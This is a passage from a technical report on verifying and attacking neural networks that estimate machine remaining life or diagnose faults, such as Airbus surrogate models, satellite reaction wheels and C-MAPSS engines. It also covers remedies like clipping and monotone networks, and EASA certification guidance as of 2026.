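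The property lets all 216 loads vary at once by up to 5% of their values. An estimated stress above 10 in the network's normalised units may change by at most 5%, and one of 10 or less may change by at most 1. A test point passes only if all 81 stresses stay within their limits.

Airbus had previously assessed stability by sampling inputs at random around each point. The team applied its new pipeline of PGD, CROWN and an exact solver to 1,000 test points, using networks trained for different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data:

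| Stage | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by PGD | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The two faster stages, PGD and CROWN, both reduced the total run time. For the 500-epoch network, leaving out PGD raised it from 320 to 827 seconds, and leaving out CROWN raised it to 580. The 23 points that remained after both stages took 307 of the 320 seconds, so a team with little time could have stopped after CROWN and left only 2.3% of the points unknown.

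The requirement itself may account for much of the failure rate of about 45%. If one load adds 100 to a stress and another subtracts 40, the stress is 60. If both loads then change by 5% in the worst direction, the stress changes by 5 + 2 = 7, or almost 12%. A network that calculated this stress perfectly would therefore fail a 5% limit. A linear model with no constant term can meet the limit only if every load pushes the stress in the same direction.

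The test is easier to pass for small stresses, because a change of 1 is at least 10% of any stress up to 10. Ducoffe and colleagues found that nearly all the counterexamples involved stresses above 10. Whether a point passes may therefore depend largely on whether it has a large stress somewhere. That would help explain why 498 more epochs of training made almost no difference. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest looking into looser limits.

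The 81 outputs also make the test stricter. If each output failed independently at 0.7% of points, about 43% of points would have at least one failure. The real failures are less evenly spread across the outputs. Ducoffe reports that most outputs are naturally robust and about 40% are problematic. The 45% is not comparable with the failure rate of an RUL estimator, which has only one output.

### Faults in satellite reaction wheels

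Longuet and colleagues, from Thales and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, studied neural networks that classify faults in a satellite's reaction wheels rather than predict remaining life. They measured how far the inputs could move before the diagnosis changed.

The full algorithm checks for four types of fault, each with three levels of urgency. Simple thresholds handle two types. Two small networks, each with one hidden layer of ten ReLU units, handle the other two, called C and D in the study. These faults cause distinctive jumps in friction, so the networks receive a histogram of the jumps instead of the raw signal.

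The team tried six kinds of disturbance and compared their strengths by the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 10·log₁₀(power of the signal / power of the disturbance)

The tests lowered the ratio of signal to disturbance to 20 decibels for scaling the whole signal and to 35 decibels for the other perturbations, except missing data, which has no such ratio. At 20 decibels the disturbance is 10% as large as the signal, and at 35 decibels it is typically about 1.8% as large.

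| Disturbance | Effect on the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Mildest of the three kinds of random noise |
| Gaussian noise | Worse than uniform noise at a similar ratio |
| Poisson noise | Worst of the three |
| Slow drift | Little change |
| Missing data, from 0.1% to 50% | Little change for most classes |
| Scaling the whole signal | Strong effect above 2% |

A network's diagnosis can stay the same when half its data is removed but change under a 3% scaling error, a difference that a single figure for "noise tolerance" would hide. A plausible reason is that removing readings at random doesn't alter the sizes of the remaining jumps, while scaling shifts them all in the same direction.

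Many of the changes were only between levels of urgency, so the results improved for every disturbance when the team checked only whether the network still detected a fault. The remaining errors were often missed faults, which are more dangerous than false alarms. Scaling was more likely to hide a real fault than to cause a false alarm, and under strong Poisson noise the share of faults that the network could miss reached 100%.

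These rates are less certain than proofs covering all the noise would be, because the team built each verified set from only ten disturbed copies. Each set also limits every histogram bar separately, so it can contain histograms that no signal would produce, and some counterexamples may be among them.

The team also looked for conditions on the histogram that guarantee a particular diagnosis without relying on individual records. For the most urgent C fault, every bar must lie below a given limit, and the sum of the bars, each multiplied by its position, must lie between 2.56 and 4.29. Using the verifier Marabou, the team proved that the network gives the right diagnosis for any histogram that meets these conditions, and all the team's histograms for that fault met them. The conditions for the least urgent C fault excluded 11% of its histograms. For the middle level, and for all D faults,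 the team found no conditions that worked.

A satellite could check such conditions in flight to determine whether the guarantee covers the current reading, which is much harder to do with a collection of proofs about old records.

### Attacks on engine-life models

Much of the evidence on models that predict remaining life comes from attacks rather than proofs. *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning*, presented by Zhou, Canady and colleagues at the PHM Society's 2020 conference, describes an attack on a long short-term memory (LSTM) network trained on C-MAPSS data. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward from earlier steps. The attacker knew the whole model and could change 21 sensor readings at each of 50 time steps, but not the three control settings.

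They ran PGD with three aims: to increase the error in either direction, to lower the estimate and to raise it. The table gives the mean absolute error in cycles, with the attack size as a share of each sensor's range:

| Attack size | Either direction | Lower the estimate | Raise the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 2% | 47.1 | 34.2 | 45.9 |
| 4% | 59.6 | 46.2 | 59.4 |
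| 6% | 68.4 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| 8% | 70.7 | 55.9 | 71.4 |
| 10% | 73.1 | 58.2 | 75.3 |

A 2% change more than tripled the error. The error then grew more slowly, and going from 8% to 10% added only 2.4 cycles in the first column. Attacks that raised the estimate increased the error more than attacks that lowered it, which is the worse of the two outcomes for safety.

The table also contains evidence that PGD did not always find the worst case. An attack that can move the estimate in either direction should cause at least as large an error as one that can only raise it, but at 8% and 10% it caused a slightly smaller one. The gap at 10% was much larger in a second model, which Zhou and colleagues trained with added Gaussian noise. There the either-direction attack caused an error of 100.6 cycles, and the attack that could only raise the estimate caused 127.9. These errors are therefore lower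 limits on the worst error that a disturbance of that size could cause.

Training with noise, a common way to make a network less sensitive, made the attacks more damaging here. Random noise in training probably does little to protect a network against disturbances that push many readings in the worst direction at once. The team's own defence blanks some readings at random, reconstructs them with another network and combines several estimates. In its best setting, it reduced the noise-trained model's error at an attack size of 10% from 100.6 to about 38 cycles, but raised the error on clean data from 16.6 to about 20.

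*Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) compares attacks on a convolutional network, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. On one engine, the attacks affected the convolutional network more than the other two from the start. The GRU's estimate of remaining life stayed almost constant for 104 cycles under FGSM, a one-step attack, and for 129 cycles under a repeated version of it. An estimate that starts to fall too late could easily delay a repair.

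### General-purpose solvers on motor networks

Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023), in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether engineers could verify neural networks without specialised tools. They compared four satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, general programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The test networks estimate two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor from nine measurements, and have at most 64 hidden units.

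With a time limit of one hour per property, MathSAT and CVC5 settled 29 of the 30 properties for ReLU networks, and Z3 and Yices2 settled 26. Solving time rose steeply with the size of the perturbation. On the 64-unit network, MathSAT proved one property in 0.07 seconds at a perturbation of 0.001, in 8 seconds at 0.01 and in 48 minutes at 0.1. The Airbus exact solver averaged about a second per point on networks with 330 hidden units. The properties differ, but the gap in solving time is large enough to suggest that specialised bounds are worth the effort.

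The verdicts did not change with the size of the perturbation. All 15 properties with an allowed deviation of 0.1 failed, even at the smallest perturbation of 0.001. Of the 15 with an allowed deviation of 1, 14 held and one remained undecided. The ReLU networks' data run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 permits almost any estimate. The failures at 0.001 are harder to explain, because the estimate would have to move a hundred times as far as the inputs. The limits may have been centred on something other than the network's own estimate, as in the engine study.

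The solvers did far worse with the logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent, two smooth curves that some networks use in place of ReLU. MathSAT settled 7 of the 60 properties for such networks, and CVC5 none. (Z3 and Yices2 do not support these functions.)

### Recurrent and transformer models

This weakness matters because an LSTM uses both functions, and researchers still publish new recurrent models that predict remaining life. *Bi-cLSTM* (2026) describes one for aircraft engines that reads each record in both directions. Other recent models use transformers, which weigh every time step against the others. *PerFormer* (2025) adapts a transformer designed for images, and *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026) combines a transformer with an LSTM to estimate bearing life.

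The formal studies of bearings and engines, by contrast, used convolutional networks. Results for those do not carry over easily. At each step an LSTM updates its memory c by

new c = f·c + i·g

where f controls how much of the old memory to keep, i controls how much new information to add, and g is that information. All four depend on the disturbed inputs, so the verifier has to bound products of uncertain quantities, and errors can build up from step to step. If f could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95, the share of the first memory that survives 50 steps could be anywhere from 0.5% to 7.7%. Transformers also multiply quantities that depend on the inputs.

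Tran et al. (2023) developed exact and approximate star-set methods for verifying recurrent networks that use ReLU without unrolling them, that is, without copying the network for every time step. These methods do not cover standard LSTMs because they are not piecewise linear. NNV, the tool that Pal and colleagues extended, has since gained support for LSTM layers, so it is at least possible to formally test an LSTM engine model. Most of the evidence on these models still comes from attacks.

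### How the perturbations compare

The studies measure different things, but it is possible to compare how far each one moved the inputs and what happened as the perturbation grew:

| Study | Largest perturbation | Beyond the recorded range? | Effect of a larger perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues, battery | 10% of the mean | Possibly | Proofs fell from 100% to 0% with noise in all features |
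| Pal and colleagues, engine | 1% or 5% of the mean | Possibly | Proofs fell from 13% to 8% in one pattern, with no change in the others |
| Ducoffe and colleagues | 5% of the value | Possibly | Not tested |
| Longuet and colleagues | 10% scaling, weaker noise | Possibly | More changed diagnoses under noise and scaling |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10% of the range | Probably not | Error rose, but more and more slowly |
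| Guidotti and colleagues | 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1 | Probably | No change in verdicts, much longer run times |

No study found that a larger perturbation made a network safer, but this is weak evidence because the true worst case can't improve as δ grows. The shape of the trend is more informative, and it differed between studies. The battery model's range grew almost in proportion to the noise, whereas the LSTM's error levelled off. The engine and motor results hardly changed, probably because of how the teams set the limits. An engineer therefore can't apply one model's curve to another model.

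None of the studies in the table sets a valid range for each input and then deliberately tests beyond it. Zhou and colleagues' attack formula clips every reading to the recorded range, so the perturbed readings probably stayed inside it. Guidotti and colleagues probably went outside the range by accident. In their sample property, one input has an upper limit of 0.1 and a perturbation of 0.1, so its recorded value is 0 and its lower limit was −0.1, unless they clipped it. In the other studies, a percentage change could push a high reading past its limit, but the results do not separate such cases. The bearing benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe has the same problem, with larger perturbations of up to 40%.

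Two studies tested networks outside their training conditions by changing the test data instead of increasing δ. Pal and colleagues describe training the battery network on data recorded at 25 °C and testing it at −10 °C, where it still passed every test with 1% noise. *Rethinking RUL Prediction* (Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou, 2025) reports a much worse result for an LSTM trained on engines with one type of fault and tested on data that included a second type. Its root-mean-square error rose from 34 to 83 cycles, and the share of true values inside its 95% intervals fell from 98% to 72%. For one engine that outlived those in training, the estimate never reached zero, even at the end of the engine's life. Proofs around test points from the original fault would probably not have revealed these errors, because small boxes around those points are unlikely to contain the windows produced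 by engines with the new fault.

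## Acting on the results

For each test point, bisection gives the largest perturbation size δ with a robustness proof and the smallest with a counterexample. Whether these are good enough depends on how wrong the readings can be in service, which the engineer has to work out from the sensor's error specification and the faults the machine could plausibly suffer.

### Comparing the two sizes with the expected error

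Data sheets often give a sensor's gain error as a percentage and its noise as a standard deviation σ. Noise has no firm maximum, so the engineer has to choose a multiple of σ as the largest expected error. If the noise is normally distributed, 99.7% of readings lie within 3σ, but a window of 120 independent readings has a 28% chance of containing at least one larger error. At 4σ the chance is 0.8%.

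The two-indicator network from earlier sections estimates 85 hours at readings of 0.8 and 0.6, and the estimate may move by 20 hours. With interval bounds, bisection proved this property at δ = 0.128 and refuted it at 0.2125. Suppose σ is 0.01, so that 4σ is 0.04, and consider three sources of error:

| Source | Error in x₁ | Error in x₂ | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sensor, 5% gain error plus noise | 0.08 | 0.07 | Below the proven size |
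| Ageing amplifier, 15% gain error plus noise | 0.16 | 0.13 | Between the two sizes |
| Loose mounting, up to 0.30 either way | 0.30 | 0.30 | Above the refuted size |

The team can accept the network for the new sensor at this test point. The proof holds until the error in x₁ reaches 0.128, which happens at a gain error of 11%. If the gain drifts by one percentage point a year, the proof will hold for six years without recalibration.

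The verdict for the ageing amplifier is unknown, so the next step is to try a tighter method. Using linear bounds resolves this case, because they prove the property up to δ = 0.18 at this point. If they had failed, the team could recalibrate the amplifier sooner or accept a larger deviation. Interval bounds already prove a limit of 24 hours at δ = 0.16, and some maintenance schedules could accommodate the extra four hours. If neither option is acceptable, anyone who wants to postpone a repair based on the estimate should treat an unknown verdict as a failure.

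With the loose mounting, the estimate can deviate by more than the limit in either direction. Readings of 1.10 and 0.90 give 55 hours, which is 30 hours too low and would probably lead to an unnecessary inspection. Readings of 0.70 and 0.30 give 110 hours, which is 25 hours too high and could leave a failing bearing in place. The overestimate deserves attention first, even though it is the smaller deviation.

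When the expected errors differ between inputs, a proof applies if the largest expected error is below the proven size. A refutation applies only if each input's change in the counterexample is within that input's expected error, because the counterexample may need a change in x₂ that the fault can't cause.

Averaging verification results over all test points can hide the results at the most important ones. If the new sensor's error is below the perturbation size proven safe at 190 of 200 points, but the other ten all come from the last 20 hours of a bearing's life, the model is not ready to support decisions about worn bearings.

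### Rejecting, clipping and flagging readings

A range check compares each reading with its limits before the network runs. When a reading fails, the simplest response is to withhold the estimate. With a sliding window, this can remove many estimates, because one bad reading stays in the window for twenty steps. If 1% of time steps contain a bad reading, independently of each other, the crew loses about 18% of its estimates. Very high readings also tend to come from badly worn bearings, so the gaps may appear when the crew most needs an estimate.

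Clipping keeps the estimates coming by replacing any reading beyond a limit with the limit itself. For a valid range from l to u, the formula is

clip(x) = l + ReLU(x − l) − ReLU(x − u)

Because the formula uses only ReLUs, an engineer can add it as an extra first layer and verify the network with clipping included. For the loose mounting, clipping reduces the worst underestimate from 30 hours to 27.5. It does not change the overestimate, because 0.70 and 0.30 are both valid readings.

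Clipping can also hide a fault. In the one-input bearing network, a loose accelerometer's reading of 1.3 gives an estimate of minus 4 hours, which anyone would question. Clipping the reading to 1 changes the estimate to 20 hours, which looks normal for a worn bearing.

A third response is to give the estimate but flag it as unreliable. The software can also flag estimates based on suspicious readings inside the valid range. For example, x₂ would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.3 in one step for the 25-hour overestimate to appear suddenly. A limit on the change per step would catch that fall, but not a slow drift. With flags, the property to verify becomes "either the software raises the flag or the estimate stays within its limit". Flags take up the crew's attention, and a crew that sees too many will start to ignore them. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities,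 warns that operators may trust an AI system's output too much or too little.

### Retraining and monotone networks

These checks do not change how the network behaves. EASA suggests in its concept paper that developers reduce the deviations by using optimisation tools to find adversarial inputs, adding these to the data and retraining. Each added window needs a label, and the original bearing's remaining life is the correct label only if the disturbance represents sensor noise rather than real wear.

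A more systematic approach is to train on the worst case around every recorded window. With r as the true remaining life, training then minimises the average of

max (f(x′) − r)² over all x′ in B(δ)

where B(δ) is the set of perturbed windows. Finding this maximum exactly at every training step would take far too long. Developers can use projected gradient descent, which may miss the worst case, or interval bounds, which exaggerate it. Training with interval bounds tends to produce networks that are easier to verify but less accurate. Adding random noise is simpler, but in the attacks on engine-life models by Zhou and colleagues it made the network more vulnerable.

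Training the network to deviate less under perturbation can also make it less responsive to wear. Suppose the true remaining life is 100 − 80x hours and the team wants the estimate to move by at most 10 hours when x changes by 0.2. A straight-line estimate can then fall by at most 50 hours per unit of x. If it is correct at x = 0.5, it gives at least 40 hours at x = 0.9, where the bearing has only 28 left. The network passes its stability test but overestimates life near failure, so the team should repeat the accuracy tests on worn bearings after this training.

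Some requirements can be built into the network instead. Ducoffe lists partial monotonicity, meaning that some inputs can move the output in only one direction, as a required property of surrogate models. The two-indicator network lacks it. When x₁ + x₂ is below 1 and x₁ is above x₂, more vibration in x₁ lengthens the estimate by 25 hours per unit. A developer can rule this out by allowing only non-negative weights in the hidden layers and non-positive weights in the output layer, so that no increase in a reading can raise the estimate.

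This makes verification almost trivial. The highest estimate in the perturbed set always occurs when every reading is at its lowest, and the lowest estimate when every reading is at its highest. Two runs of the network therefore give the exact worst case, however large the network is:

D(δ) = max( f(x − δ) − f(x), f(x) − f(x + δ) )

With these sign limits, a ReLU network can produce an estimate that falls faster and faster as the load rises, but not one that falls steeply and then levels off, as the standard L10 formula for bearing life does. Adding units that compute min(s, 0) removes this restriction. Indicators with no fixed direction of effect, such as the crest factor, should stay unconstrained. The two-run shortcut does not cover these inputs, so the team needs a verifier for them.

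### Recomputing the verdicts

How much work a change creates depends mainly on whether it alters the network's weights:

| Change | Verdicts that still stand | Verdicts to recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting out-of-range readings | All proofs, and counterexamples inside the range | Points whose only known counterexample is outside the range |
| Clipping | All proofs, and counterexamples inside the range | Counterexamples outside the range, replayed with clipping |
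| Flagging | All verdicts on the network itself | The property for unflagged estimates |
| Retraining | None | All, starting with the old counterexamples |
| Monotone network | None | All, with two runs per point if every perturbed input is monotone |
| Different sensor, same inputs | All | None, but the expected error changes |

The entries for clipping assume that the recorded window is inside the valid range. If a counterexample disappears after clipping or rejection, the verdict becomes unknown, because there may be another violation inside the range.

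Moving the network to different hardware also needs fresh checks. For a change of platform alone, EASA generally expects the work on the trained model to stand. The applicant repeats the work on the deployed version, including the verification of its stability and robustness. A bound on the difference between the two versions can carry a proof across. If their estimates differ by at most τ for every permitted input, a proven deviation of ε becomes at most

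ε + 2τ

because the difference can affect both the original and the disturbed estimate. With τ = 0.05 hours, a 20-hour proof becomes a 20.1-hour proof. Comparing the versions on test windows gives only a lower limit on τ, since the difference could be larger elsewhere.

### Are out-of-range tests pointless behind a range check?

A counterexample at 1.05 can't occur in use if a range check stops every reading above 1, which is a good reason to fix failures inside the range first. But it can still occur wherever the network runs without that check or with one that is set incorrectly.

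The range check on a network's inputs may be missing or wrong. A team may reuse the network in another product without copying the code that performs the check. The limits may also be on the wrong scale. For an indicator with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, a valid range of 0 to 1 becomes −2 to 3 after standardisation. If a programmer applies the standardised limits to the raw readings, the check accepts values up to three times the true maximum. Nobody is likely to notice, because a check that is too loose causes no false alarms.

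Even a correct check can create inputs that the designers never considered. Suppose a vibration signal has a peak of 8 g, a root mean square of 2 g and a crest factor of 4, and the peak's upper limit is 6 g. After clipping, the network receives 6 g, 2 g and 4. No real signal can have these values, because a peak of 6 g and a root mean square of 2 g give a crest factor of 3. Tests on recorded windows would never include this combination.

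The out-of-range test also shows how much the system relies on the range check. If the estimate stays within its limits up to twice the valid range, a badly set check does little harm. If the estimate leaves those limits just outside the valid range, the check becomes a safety function and needs its own requirements and tests. EASA's concept paper calls for testing both the trained and the deployed model on out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike the training data, and makes no exception for systems with a range check.

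### Do worst-case boxes contain too many impossible inputs?

Another objection is that a box lets every reading err independently, so the network may fail on a window that no machine could produce. A more precise description of the fault can exclude such windows. If both indicators come from the same loose accelerometer, their errors may never differ by more than 0.05. Adding that condition to the property excludes the readings 0.70 and 0.30 and reduces the worst overestimate from 25 hours to 21.25, which still exceeds the 20-hour limit.

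For an amplifier fault, the permitted set can shrink from a box to a line. The fault multiplies the whole signal by one factor, so the perturbed window is

x′ = x + a·v

where a might run from −0.15 to 0.15. The entries of v equal the recorded values for indicators that grow with the signal and zero for the crest factor, which does not change because it is a ratio. A star set needs only one coefficient for this, even with 120 inputs. The proof then covers amplifier faults and nothing else, so the team has to justify every condition it adds. If the two errors above could really differ by 0.10, a proof based on 0.05 would miss some real windows.

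A probabilistic guarantee gives little weight to unlikely combinations of perturbations. It suits ordinary noise, whose distribution engineers can measure. Loose mountings and broken wires are harder to model, because a team rarely has enough examples to estimate the distribution of the errors they cause. The acceptable probability also depends on how often the model runs. One estimate an hour for each of 100 bearings makes 876,000 estimates a year, so a 99.9% guarantee per estimate would still permit about 876 violations a year. A crew that acts on a single estimate would find that hard to accept, but a crew that waits for several consistent estimates might accept it if the errors don't persist.

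It is reasonable to use worst-case proofs for faults that can push many readings in the same direction, and probabilities for independent noise. If the model already passes over the full box, neither refinement is necessary.

### The file of evidence

Another party should be able to repeat both the calculation and the decision. EASA's concept paper requires applicants to keep the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and the tools that transformed the data under configuration control, so that each version is identifiable and recoverable. A robustness judgement needs more than that:

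| Keep on file | Reason |
|---|---|
| Network file, scaling constants and any clipping code | A proof applies to one exact version |
| Valid range of each input and its source | Others can tell which tests went beyond the range |
| Sensor error, multiple of σ and list of faults | These determine the expected error |
| Test points, selection rule and random seed | Others can see whether worn bearings are missing |
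| Property files, tool version, settings and time limits | An "unknown" may depend on any of these |
| Every verdict, with the proven and refuted sizes | Leaving out unknowns distorts the failure rate |
| Full counterexamples and their outputs on the deployed system | Anyone can replay them |
| Proof certificates, if the tool produces them | A separate program can check them |
| The decision on each failure and unknown, with reasons | Others can disagree with a specific step |

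The last row is easy to neglect. Two engineers with the same verdicts can reach different decisions because one expects a sensor error of 3σ and the other 4σ, so the file should state the expected error. It should also include results from abandoned versions of the property. If a team raised the allowed deviation from 20 to 24 hours after seeing a failure, the change may be justified, but a reviewer needs to know that it came after the failure.

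### Aviation guidance at the end of 2026

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, EASA calls formal methods "promising" for showing robustness and suggests them for finding adversarial inputs. It also expects specific methods such as these to be needed to check that a model keeps its properties after conversion for the target hardware. But it says formal methods appear "limited to local evaluations". This limit matters because EASA wants evidence of stability across the whole operational design domain, and proofs around 200 test points would be only part of that evidence. EASA also describes the paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, so a proof is not guaranteed to count as evidence.

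EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where a human may not be present. The announcement mentions no change to the role of formal methods.

Binding rules are being developed separately. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not yet published its responses when Ryan (2026) reported on the proposal that September in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Ryan also reported that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

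For ground maintenance, the principle in EASA's conference paper on AI tools used by approved organisations may matter more. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output for safety without such verification. An estimator could therefore need much less supporting evidence if the crew inspects every bearing anyway than if the crew postpones inspections because of the estimates.

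EASA expected the research project MLEAP to refine its guidance on robustness. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues summarise the project, which ended in May 2024, in *MLEAP*. One of its three tasks covered how to check that a model still performs well when its inputs are noisy or corrupted, and aimed to recommend methods that the team had tested. They also note that EASA's idea of robustness includes outliers, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial cases, and can differ from that in ISO/IEC standards. None of the project's three applications (air traffic speech recognition, damage detection in images and collision avoidance) predicts remaining life. Collision avoidance is the closest, because its inputs are a few physical quantities. The project's recommendations are contractors' advice and do not bind EASA to accept any method.

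The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 has been delayed again. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the working group drafting it, now gives a planned publication date of 31 December 2026 instead of June. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. According to SAE International & EUROCAE, the 2025 draft covered only models that learn offline from labelled data and do not adapt in service, up to design assurance level C on a scale where A is the most critical. A maintenance estimator like the Collins one would probably fit within those limits. The SAE and EUROCAE overview of the draft does not specify what formal proofs would count for, so a company can't yet plan on using one to replace any particular test.

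Bezzecchi and colleagues write that formal methods are still being explored as an accepted means of compliance in Europe. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration agrees on the evidence with the applicant for each project, as it did with Collins for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. An applicant there could propose robustness proofs for a bearing model now, but would have to negotiate with the agency how much they count as evidence.
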